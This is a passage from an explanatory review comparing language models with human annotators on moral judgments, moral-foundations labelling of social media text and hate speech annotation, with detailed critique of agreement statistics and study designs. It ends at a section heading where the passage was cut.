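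Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to treating the crowd's typical answer as the correct one. The average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight is close to the truth, which a scale can confirm, but moral questions have no such check. They point to prejudice against Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe, and to slavery, which people once widely defended. A model trained on such opinions would repeat them.

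Talat and colleagues add that moral views improve through argument. If a crowd worker calls something wrong, others can ask why, and the worker can change their mind. Delphi combines thousands of workers' answers into a verdict that none of them gave and nobody has to defend.

### Describing judgments or prescribing conduct

The developers' main reply is that Delphi is descriptive, meaning it predicts how people judge acts without telling anyone how to behave. They say they do not endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on daily life. They also argue that learning from many people's examples leaves researchers less room to impose their own values than writing rules would.

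Jiang and colleagues take Delphi's approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for shared principles in many people's judgments of particular cases. They say this is useful even if objective moral truths don't exist, because it still describes what people believe. If such truths do exist, refining common sense may lead toward them. Rawls later argued that principles of justice must sometimes overrule popular judgments, and Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi covers only half of his method.

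Talat and colleagues answer that a system which judges new acts is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. Delphi's wording supports them, because it outputs "It's rude" when the descriptive claim would be "most of our annotators would call this rude". A developer could fix this by rewording the output. But people have also used Delphi's verdicts as guidance, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that it only describes moral judgments. Its developers used it to choose more moral sentences for stories, and others used it to steer characters in text games away from harmful acts.

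The bias test raises the same difficulty. A perfect description of a prejudiced crowd would include its prejudices, yet the developers counted every denial of a human right as an error. They also collected corrected answers to about 78,000 questions from Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and used them to train an improved version called Delphi+. It denied rights in 0.7% of the test's cases, down from 1.3% for Delphi. Another version combines Delphi's predictions with ten written rules, such as "do not kill". It did 3.7 percentage points better on morally charged trick questions and 2 points worse on the Norm Bank. Both changes are sensible if people might rely on the system for guidance, but neither is needed to describe the crowd's views.

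Röttger and colleagues want dataset creators to decide in advance whether annotators should give their opinions or apply a rule. The dispute resembles that choice. Users read Delphi's answers as rules, although its annotators had given opinions.

### Three claims behind one accuracy figure

People who call a model accurate on moral questions may mean that it predicts what its annotators say. There is good evidence that Delphi and the newer models do this far better than chance, at least for short, ordinary scenarios.

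They may instead mean that it predicts what people in general think, which requires representative annotators. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's annotators as mainly educated, white Americans. When asked about eating with the left hand in India, Delphi answered "it is normal", although many people there find it offensive. ETHICS did better in one check. Ten workers from India relabelled each short commonsense scenario, and their majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. But these scenarios had already passed a filter for agreement, so the result is weak evidence about moral questions on which countries differ.

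The boldest claim is that the model's moral judgments are correct. No survey can establish this, however large or representative, because a model could perfectly predict the views of a prejudiced public and still be wrong. Someone who condemned slavery when most people accepted it would have scored badly on a test built from majority labels. Popular judgments can still count as evidence, as they do in Rawls's method. That evidence is most convincing where nearly everyone agrees after reflection, but nobody needs a model's advice on questions like whether it is wrong to kick a dog for fun.

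### Same verdict, different reasons

A model may reach the same verdict as human annotators but give different reasons. Machidon and colleagues chose 100 items from each part of ETHICS, favouring those that seemed to depend on a moral consideration. Three people from a pool of five judged each item and recorded their reasons, and seven language models did the same under matching instructions.

When people and models judged a commonsense item morally wrong, they could select any of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. They had to classify each excuse as irrelevant to the duty, impossible to overcome, morally right or morally wrong. Justice items had categories such as "deserved" and "not deserved". The other two parts collected short written reasons, which the researchers have not yet analysed.

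Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time. With three annotators and two possible answers per item, that means about 18% of items split two to one, even though every item had passed the original consensus filter. The best model's kappa was 0.857 against the human majority, compared with 0.755 among the annotators. These figures imply chance agreement of about 22% for the model and 51% for people. A rate near 50% makes more sense when each item has two answers, and the 22% probably comes from pooling tasks that use different labels. If chance agreement were 51% for the model too, its kappa would be about 0.77, close to the annotators' figure.

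The researchers compared the ticked principles using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one person ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3.

| Stated grounds | Between people | Between the three commercial models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
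| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason, justice items (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People overlapped less with models than with each other, but the difference was modest, especially for the principles behind excuses, where people hardly agreed among themselves. More strikingly, the commercial models closely resembled one another, so a user who asks three of them for an opinion will get less variety than from three people.

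People and models differed most clearly on excuses. In one item, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All the people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models seem to have responded to the wrongdoing in the scene and missed the question of whether it affected the duty to pay. People also cited promise-keeping much more often than models did.

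Sometimes different reasons led to different verdicts. All three annotators thought the truck seller deserved a recommendation, apparently because a favor should be returned. The commercial models disagreed, and Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models required something closer to a formal entitlement.

The study's five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so they cannot represent people in general. A model that ticks "morally wrong" may also just have understood the category differently. The researchers stress that a model's stated reasons do not show how it reached its verdict. The study measured these stated reasons, which matter to anyone who reads an explanation before deciding whether to accept the verdict.

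A model that judges on different grounds might also reach different verdicts in unfamiliar cases, but Machidon and colleagues did not test this. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of moral tests for language models, describes a related 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues. On standard published scenarios, language models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. Those models are now old, but ETHICS would not have exposed the weakness because its items rarely include irrelevant details.

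## Finding moral values in text, where language models outscored annotators

Annotators who look for moral values in a text record which values the author appeals to, but unlike Delphi, they don't judge whether anything is right or wrong. Social scientists use such labels to study, for example, whether moral language on Twitter predicts violence at protests. In 2020, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues called human annotation the most accurate way to measure moral sentiment in text in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. Two studies from 2025 found that language models outperformed most annotators. A third, which used some of the same texts, found that prompted models missed much of what annotators found.

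### Five foundations and three collections of text

Most of this research takes its categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that people everywhere are born with a few kinds of moral intuition, called foundations, which cultures then develop differently. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the problem each foundation is supposed to have solved for human ancestors. The examples in this table are invented.

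| Foundation and its opposite | Ancestral problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting children | "Nobody should sleep outside in this weather" |
| Fairness / cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | "She paid the same dues and got half the benefits" |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Holding a group together | "You don't quit your team in the final week" |
| Authority / subversion | Getting on within a hierarchy | "He's the judge, so show some respect" |
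| Sanctity / degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | "That chapel is holy ground, not a film set" |

Some papers call the last foundation purity. The theory describes people's moral concerns without endorsing any of them. Zangari and colleagues report that surveys have found the same five foundations in many cultures, though the fit was imperfect in Sweden. Theorists have proposed adding liberty and splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. If the boundaries between the foundations are unclear, even careful annotators will disagree.

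Researchers mostly rely on three collections of English text. Skorski and Landowska (2025) used all three in *Beyond Human Judgment* and counted the labels in each. The last column gives their agreement scores (PABAK) for the five foundations.

| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 33,686 tweets on seven topics | 23, trained | 3.8 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
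| Reddit | 17,885 comments on politics and everyday life | 6, trained | 3.4 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News | 54,867 passages from news articles | 654 crowd workers | 1.3 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

A PABAK of 0.33 means that two annotators gave the same answer about two thirds of the time. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, the researchers who collected the news labels chose a crowd because they worried that an earlier word list by a few experts did not reflect how most people use moral words.

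PABAK makes agreement on the rarer foundations look better than it was. For positive appeals to sanctity in tweets, Hoover and colleagues report PABAK scores between 0.76 and 0.98, depending on the topic, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.10 to 0.28.

Some of this disagreement was deliberate. The Twitter annotators followed a coding guide and trained together, but the researchers also told them not to use shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgment. They were all undergraduates at one Californian university, and 10 of the 13 that Hoover and colleagues describe called themselves liberal to some degree. (It is unclear why the later count is 23.)

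The majority label in the Twitter collection also needs care, because it requires only that at least half of the annotators agree. Most of the tweets about the 2016 US election had four annotators, so a two-to-two tie was enough for a positive label. Of the positive labels on that topic decided by an even number of annotators, 61% came from ties.

### A fourth coder in 2017

*Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) includes an early comparison between a model and a person. Three trained annotators labelled 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, and their majority vote served as the reference labels. The researchers trained a neural network on these labels and gave it facts from Wikipedia about the people and organisations in each tweet. One such fact might be that Chris Christie was a governor, which helps explain why a tweet about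 him might concern authority. A fourth person then labelled 300 of the tweets after minimal training.

The network had a higher F1 than the fourth coder for loyalty (69.5 against 62.2) and a lower one for sanctity (54.8 against 61.8). Averaged over the five foundations, the network scored 68 and the coder 69. The coder was clearly better at recognising tweets with no moral content (78 against 69).

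Lin and colleagues concluded that their system performed about as well as a single human annotator. But the system had learned from thousands of labels by the same three people who produced the reference labels, while the annotator had little chance to learn how those three labeled. The annotator was also barely trained, so a score near 69 was a low standard for comparison.

### GPT-4 against six annotators

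Zero-shot prompting removes the network's advantage, because the model is given none of the annotators' labels. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, tested several prompted models on the everyday part of the Reddit collection, where people discuss conflicts with friends, partners and relatives. They removed comments that had only one annotator, low annotator confidence, or both a "non-moral" label and a moral one. This left 2,837 of the 5,366 everyday comments and probably made the task easier.

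The researchers then made a leave-one-out comparison. For each of the six annotators, they took the comments that person had labelled and built a reference from the other annotators' answers. They scored both the annotator and the models against this reference. A value counted as present if at least half of the remaining annotators had marked it, so when only three people had labelled a comment, a single "yes" from the remaining two was enough.

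The researchers tried two prompting methods. One asked in a single step whether a comment was moral and which foundations it expressed. The other first asked whether the comment was moral and then, if it was, which foundations it expressed. The weighted F1 in this table gives more weight to annotators with more labels.

| Measure | Annotators | GPT-4, one step | GPT-4, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
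| Five foundations, weighted F1 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Five foundations, unweighted F1 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Moral or not, F1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Moral or not, accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 beat the average annotator on the moral foundations only with the two-step prompt. With the one-step prompt, it did slightly worse than people. GPT-3.5 did better with the one-step prompt, scoring a weighted F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the two-step prompt.

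In separating moral from non-moral text, GPT-4 had a lower F1 than the annotators but higher accuracy. One unusual annotator explains much of this. This annotator mostly labelled comments as non-moral and left most of the moral ones unlabelled, so their grading used comments with hardly any moral content. On those comments, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.97 but an F1 of only 0.20, compared with the annotator's F1 of 0.67. For the other five annotators, GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.91 and theirs averaged 0.82, and only one of the five did better than GPT-4.

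Bulla and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the best annotator for each moral foundation. These annotators scored higher, with an overall F1 of 0.71 to GPT-4's 0.69.

| Foundation | Best annotator's F1 | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Sanctity | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The bottom three rows are based on very few comments. The paper does not give their number, but we can infer it from recall, the share of positive items found. If a foundation has four positive items, recall can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Every recall figure for authority, whether from a model or a person, is one of these values, so authority probably had four positive items. By the same reasoning, sanctity probably had about 14 and loyalty about 18.

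On authority, the best annotator found all four comments and wrongly flagged four others, while GPT-4 found three and wrongly flagged about 19. GPT-4's low precision is a real weakness, but finding or missing one more comment would have changed anyone's recall by 25 points. Picking the best of six people after seeing the scores also favours whoever was lucky, especially with only four comments to find. GPT-4 matched the best annotators on care and fairness, which are more common.

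The comparison with people covers only everyday conflicts. Bulla and colleagues also tested the models on comments about US politics but did not publish the annotators' scores on those comments. Against the majority label, GPT-4's F1 was 0.49 on politics and 0.61 on everyday life. Annotators also agreed less about politics. Social scientists often want these labels for political text, where the evidence that GPT-4 can replace an annotator is weaker.

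### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote treats a careful annotator and a careless one as equals. Skorski and Landowska instead used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their answers accordingly. For a text *i* whose true category is *z*ᵢ, the model gives

Pr(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*y*ᵢ*ⱼ* | *k*)

π*ₖ* is the share of all texts that belong to category *k*, and *y*ᵢ*ⱼ* is the answer annotator *j* gave. θ*ⱼ*(*y*ᵢ*ⱼ* | *k*) is the probability that annotator *j* gives this answer to a text that really belongs to *k*. The symbol ∏ multiplies these probabilities across everyone who labelled the text.

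Suppose that 20% of texts express care, and three annotators read one of them. Annotator A marks care in 80% of the texts that express it and in 10% of those that don't. B is more cautious and marks 50% and 5%. C marks only 40% and 2%. A says that this text expresses care, and the other two say it doesn't. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | If care is present | If care is absent |
|---|---|---|
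| Share of texts | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A says "yes" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B says "no" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C says "no" | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.048 | 0.074 |

The probability that the text expresses care is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.074), or about 39%. A majority vote would have recorded "no". The model gives more weight to A's "yes" because B and C often overlook care, so their "no" labels are weak evidence that it is absent.

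Nobody knows the true categories in advance, so the method estimates everything at once by finding the shares and error rates that make the recorded answers most probable. It gives more weight to annotators whose answers fit well with other people's. Skorski and Landowska also built in a mild assumption that each annotator is right more often than wrong. Without it, the method could swap "present" and "absent" and fit the answers equally well.

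Like a majority vote, the method can't correct mistakes that annotators share, as when students with similar politics all overlook appeals to authority.

### Ranks and error rates

Skorski and Landowska applied this model to more than 250,000 human annotations and ran three language models on all the texts: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each language model the names of the five foundations without definitions and asked whether the text expressed each one. They then ranked each language model among the human annotators by balanced accuracy.

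Across three models, three collections and five foundations, 38 of the models' 45 rankings were at the 75th percentile or above. Most of the exceptions involved fairness. A fourth model, GPT-5 mini, ranked only near the middle for three of the five foundations when the researchers tested it on the news passages.

The models' results were much weaker for judging whether a text had any moral content at all. On Reddit comments, the average annotator had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 74% for Claude, 68% for DeepSeek and 62% for Llama. DeepSeek and Llama were at the 14th percentile, or one seventh, so each seems to have come last when ranked with the six annotators. On Twitter, all three models ranked near the middle. They did very well on the news passages, but Skorski and Landowska warn that this category is unreliable there, because the crowd workers recorded only the values they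 found and never marked a passage as non-moral.

These failures are consistent with the models' good ranks for single foundations. A model that wrongly finds each of the five foundations in a few texts will wrongly find at least one in many texts. If its false positive rate were 17% for each foundation and the errors were independent, it would find moral content in 61% of the texts that have none (1 − 0.83⁵). The errors probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but a researcher measuring how much of a forum is moral talk should not simply add up the models' answers.

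On average, people missed 52.7% of the texts that expressed a given value, while models missed 19.4%. Models wrongly flagged more of the other texts, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. The paper calls this a slight increase in false positives, but the average hides a large difference between collections. This table gives the rates for each collection, calculated from the published figures.

| Collection | Missed by people | Missed by models | Wrongly flagged by people | Wrongly flagged by models |
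|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 50% | 15% | 6% | 17% |
| Twitter | 51% | 18% | 8% | 19% |
| News | 58% | 23% | 15% | 13% |

On the two collections with trained annotators, the models wrongly flagged two to three times as many texts as people did. Claude flagged care in 36% of the tweets labeled in the reference as not expressing it, compared with 7% for the average annotator. People raised false alarms more often than the models only on the news collection, which crowd workers annotated.

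Balanced accuracy favours the models because it gives misses and false alarms the same weight, however rare the value is. In the Hurricane Sandy tweets that Lin and colleagues used, 43% expressed care and 4% expressed sanctity. At the average error rates above, people would mislabel 28% of texts for a value as common as care, and models 18%. People would mislabel only 12% for a value as rare as sanctity, compared with 16% for models. People would make fewer mistakes in total when less than about 15% of texts express the value. A historian searching an archive for every appeal to sanctity may still prefer the model, since false alarms can be thrown out later. But someone using the model to estimate how common such appeals are would get an inflated number.

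Safety filters can also prevent a model from labelling a text. In a side experiment, Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10% of the Twitter data sent to an OpenAI model, flagging it as abusive or sexual. The rejection rate for the three main models was below 1%. Losing a tenth of the tweets would distort any study of heated arguments, because many of the most hostile ones would be missing.

### A reference that the tested model helped to set

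Skorski and Landowska entered each language model into the Dawid–Skene calculation as one more annotator. Its answers therefore influenced the reference that graded it.

For example, the earlier text with a 39% chance of expressing care could also go to a language model that marks care in 80% of the texts that express it and 16% of those that don't. If the model marks care, the two products become 0.048 × 0.80 and 0.074 × 0.16, and the probability of care rises to 76%. If it doesn't, the probability drops to 13%. Either way, the reference moves toward the model's answer. In the first case, the model's answer is counted as mostly right, and those of annotators B and C, who didn't mark care, as mostly wrong.

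The same is true of every person in the calculation, so the procedure does not treat language models differently. But the effect is largest where people supplied few labels. News passages had an average of 1.3 human labels each, so an added language model supplied about 43% of all the labels. Each crowd worker labelled only about 112 passages, while the model labelled every passage, so the method had far more data for estimating the model's labelling tendencies than any person's.

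This influence does not guarantee a good rank, as GPT-5 mini's results on the same news passages show, and its size is unknown. Researchers could measure it, for example, by estimating the reference from human labels alone and grading the model against that, as Bulla and colleagues did with simple votes. Skorski and Landowska criticise that study because a ranking of so few annotators is statistically fragile. The criticism is fair, but leaving the tested annotator out of the reference does remove this influence.

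### One expert and three examples

An expert who rereads the texts should be able to confirm whether people really miss half of all moral appeals. Skorski and Landowska had one independent expert examine posts where a model had found substantially more moral content than the annotators. The expert agreed with the model in most cases, and they conclude that annotators systematically miss moral content.

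The researchers chose only posts where the model had identified more moral values than people did. This sample can show that some of the extra findings were justified, but not how often the model missed values that people had found, or how often annotators make errors in general. "Most cases" could also be true even if there were many false alarms. The paper leaves the details to its supplementary material and does not mention whether the expert knew which answer came from the model. The low agreement among trained annotators is another reason to want more than one expert.

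The paper gives three examples in which Claude found moral values and no annotator did. In one, a Reddit user asks whether President Macron of France should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Claude labelled the comment with care, fairness and authority. Authority is reasonable, since the comment proposes removing a ruler. Claude justified care by saying that the word "dictator" implies concern for people under the regime, but the user may not have felt any. The annotators' training guide warned against this kind of speculation about a writer's intentions.

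In another example, a user scolds someone for not reporting a stolen cat to the police. The annotators seem to have missed an appeal to care, because the user is clearly worried about the cat. But Claude also labeled the comment as an appeal to authority, on the grounds that it appeals to the police to restore order. Telling someone to report a theft is practical advice and doesn't necessarily express respect for authority.

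The remaining example concerns a therapist who repeated a client's secret. The user makes a moral judgment, calling this "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude selected all five foundations for the comment. It included sanctity because it interpreted the comment as treating confidentiality as sacred. Selecting every foundation does little to distinguish one moral value from another.

The annotators may have noticed the judgment in the therapist comment after all. The Reddit collection has a separate label, "thin morality", for moral language that fits no particular foundation. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* explains that this label covers general words such as "wrong" or "good". An annotator who gave the comment this label would have recognized it as moral but would still be counted as finding none of the five values.

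The three examples support the weaker claim that people sometimes overlook moral appeals in casual writing, but they equally support the idea that Claude applies too many moral labels.

### Opposite conclusions from the same comments

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Beyond Human Judgment*. It reported that prompted models systematically failed to detect moral content and that developers should fine-tune a classifier instead. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Reddit collection. This table shows the share of positive comments that Claude missed in each paper.

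| Foundation | *The Moral Gap* | *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the rule for combining labels. In *The Moral Gap*, a comment counted as expressing a value if any annotator had marked it. This rule keeps subtle appeals that only one person noticed, but it also keeps every mistaken label. If three annotators each independently mark loyalty in 5% of the comments that lack it, the rule will wrongly label 14% of those comments, compared with less than 1% under a majority vote. A model that correctly leaves these comments unmarked gets a false negative for each one.

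The rule also makes it impossible to compare models with people. An annotator who marks a value makes the reference positive, so no annotator can produce a false positive.

The combining rule can't explain every difference between the two papers' results. For care, Claude wrongly flagged 19% of comments in the earlier paper and 15% in the later one. The earlier paper should have had the lower rate, because its any-annotator rule leaves only comments in which nobody saw care, and these should be the easiest to leave unmarked. The two papers' prompts may have had different effects, or Claude's own answers may have led the later method to label some of these comments as expressing care.

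*Moral Association Graph* uses another rule, treating a tweet as moral only if no annotator called it non-moral, and as non-moral only if every annotator did. This keeps 12,410 of the more than 30,000 tweets in the Twitter collection. If two annotators call a tweet non-moral and one calls it moral, the tweet is "non-moral" under a majority vote, "moral" under the any-annotator rule and excluded under this one. Under Dawid–Skene, its label depends on who the three annotators were.

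*The Moral Gap* fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, on four fifths of a collection and tested it on the rest. It also trained the model on one collection and tested it on the other. The F1 scores are averaged over the five foundations.

| Model | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same collection | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other collection | 0.49 | 0.60 |
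| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, more detailed prompt | 0.45 | 0.56 |

DeBERTa's large lead on familiar text shrank to a few points on unfamiliar text. One likely reason for the lead is that DeBERTa was trained on labels that counted a value as present if any annotator marked it, so it learned to predict whether at least one would. Claude was prompted to judge the text itself, and a careful reader who didn't know the labeling rule would have lost points in the same way.

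The published scores may also overstate DeBERTa's performance. For detecting authority in Reddit text, the paper reports that DeBERTa had a false negative rate of 14% and a recall of 64%. At any single threshold these must add up to 100%, so the two figures must come from different thresholds. Claude could give only one yes-or-no answer.

The more detailed prompt led models to find more values, which mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. With it, Claude found moral content in 93% of the Reddit comments where any annotator had seen some, up from 82%, but also in 63% of the comments where no annotator had, up from 37%.

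DeBERTa's best scores depend on training text from the same source as the test text, so a researcher with a new collection of speeches or posts can't count on matching them. Hoover and colleagues had already advised researchers to label part of any new collection themselves, because moral language varies with the topic. The name of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in police custody in Baltimore, is likely to carry a very different moral meaning in a tweet tagged #BlackLivesMatter than in one tagged #AllLivesMatter.

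## Language models compared with people as hate speech annotators

Labelling part of every new collection takes time and money, so researchers have tested whether a language model could do it instead. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an influential early test, compared ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with Mechanical Turk workers. Both received the same instructions for classifying 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each label cost about a thirtieth as much.

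"Accurate" here meant agreeing with trained political science students. Two students labelled each text, and the researchers counted only the texts on which both agreed. This left out the cases the students found hardest. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and which side it took on Section 230, a US law on the liability of internet platforms, but none was hate speech detection.

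ChatGPT gave the same label in two runs 91% of the time, or 97% when set to be less random. Agreement between different people was lower, at 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers, but the fair human equivalent would be one person labelling the same texts twice. Consistency also didn't guarantee accuracy. On a yes-or-no question about tweets from 2023, ChatGPT matched the students only 59% of the time, partly because the instructions included no example of tweets about particular users being suspended.

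### Training a classifier on human or model labels

In a test closer to content moderation, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model labels as training data for small classifiers that detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Annotators find this hostility difficult to label because they have to separate it from criticism of immigration policy.

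The researchers collected comments posted under the videos of six German political parties and used Meta's Llama 3.3 to select 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these by answering two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. At least three workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the researchers used the majority label as the reference for testing. A single worker labelled each of the other 3,800, which the researchers used for training. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 label the whole pool using the same questions.

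Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the human training labels at $316 and the cost of GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool at $28. The first figure assumes that each of the 5,000 comments accounted for an equal share of the $416 total bill. Several people labelled each test comment, however, so the workers gave 8,150 labels in total. Dividing the bill by label instead puts the cost of the training set at about $194. GPT-5.2 was still far cheaper, but anyone who uses it this way also has to pay people to label a test set.

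The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels. The table shows F1 averaged over the two classes. The larger sets contain the whole pool except the 1,200 test comments.

| Source of training labels | German BERT | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 3,800 comments | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, 3,800 comments | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
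| GPT-5.2, 24,774 comments | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, 24,774 comments | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

When trained on equal numbers of comments, three classifiers performed about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with crowd workers' labels, and ModernGBERT performed better with GPT-5.2's. When trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool of comments, every classifier except German BERT performed better than with the human labels. This is a strong result for GPT-5.2 because the reference labels came from the same crowd workers who supplied the human training labels.

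One possible reason is that the workers differed in strictness. In the main round of labelling, one called 37% of comments anti-immigrant and another only 16%. Since each training comment had one label, the classifier learned from a mixture of six standards, whereas GPT-5.2 presumably applied one. Majority labels might have made better training data, but they would have cost about three times as much per comment.

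Hakimi and colleagues also tried active learning, in which the classifier chooses the comments that people label next so that fewer labels are needed. It gave little or no advantage over choosing comments at random. The pool already consisted of relevant comments, so the method might help more on unfiltered text.

The classifiers trained on model labels were more often highly confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. The human-trained classifiers had a confidence above 0.90 in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's full set of labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

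### Matching the agreement among attentive people

The TikTok study used crowd workers' labels as the standard. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, instead asked whether models agree with careful readers as well as careful readers agree with one another. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. All three were PhD students trained in political science, and each labelled the texts without discussing them with the others. Thirteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same codebook of written instructions.

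Nearly all the texts were political, but no task concerned toxicity or hate speech. Most tasks covered subjects such as taxes or gun control, though three were closer to toxicity and moral classification.

| Task | Texts | Krippendorff's alpha among the three people | Average agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from an election experiment | 0.87 | 99% |
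| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

On emotive rhetoric, the three people agreed no more than chance would predict, so a model could match their level of agreement by guessing.

Across the seven tasks with the highest human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among people. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between models and people, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and people. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it stays close to their consensus. For example, if two people each independently depart from the consensus on 20% of texts, they will agree with each other on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gives the consensus answer will agree with each of them on 80%.

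Models and people also struggled with the same texts. On the seven more reliable tasks, models matched a given person about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they didn't. The models disagreed more with one another on those texts too. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models answering "yes". It averaged 0.075 on texts where the people were unanimous and 0.25 on texts that split them. (Two dissenters among 13 models would give 0.26.)

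The researchers use "observational equivalence" to mean that these patterns give little reason to prefer an attentive person's labels to a capable model's. The patterns don't show that either set of labels is correct. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The researchers partly addressed this concern with three further studies whose original codebooks were available. On sentences from British party manifestos, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, compared with 0.45 among the coders themselves.

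### Crowd workers as a standard of comparison

A model may outperform crowd workers only because the workers were not paying attention. Nakamura and colleagues gave the same codebooks to 165 American crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts for one task. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The workers consistently agreed less with the three PhD students than the models did.

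Five specialists labelled the same texts for two of the tasks, one on climate change as a security issue and one on fiscal conditions in World Bank loans. The table shows how often each group gave the same answer as a specialist.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| The three PhD students | 90.0% | 55.5% |
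| Language models | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Crowd workers | 68.3% | 65.8% |

The crowd workers did badly on the easy texts, and carelessness is a more likely explanation than a different interpretation. On the hard texts, they agreed with the specialists slightly more often than the other annotators did. That lead may be luck, since there were only 20 hard texts, but it is difficult to argue from these results that the workers understood the texts less well. The texts were also chosen by how well models agreed on them, which favoured the models on the easy half.

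Crowd workers can do much better when researchers screen them. Hakimi and colleagues hid instructions among the comments to check whether people were reading, and dropped two of their eight recruits after a qualification round. The term "crowd worker" refers to how someone was recruited, so we can infer little from it about how carefully they read. The low standard of crowd work in 2023 probably accounts for some of ChatGPT's lead.

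### How the wording of a rule changes the result

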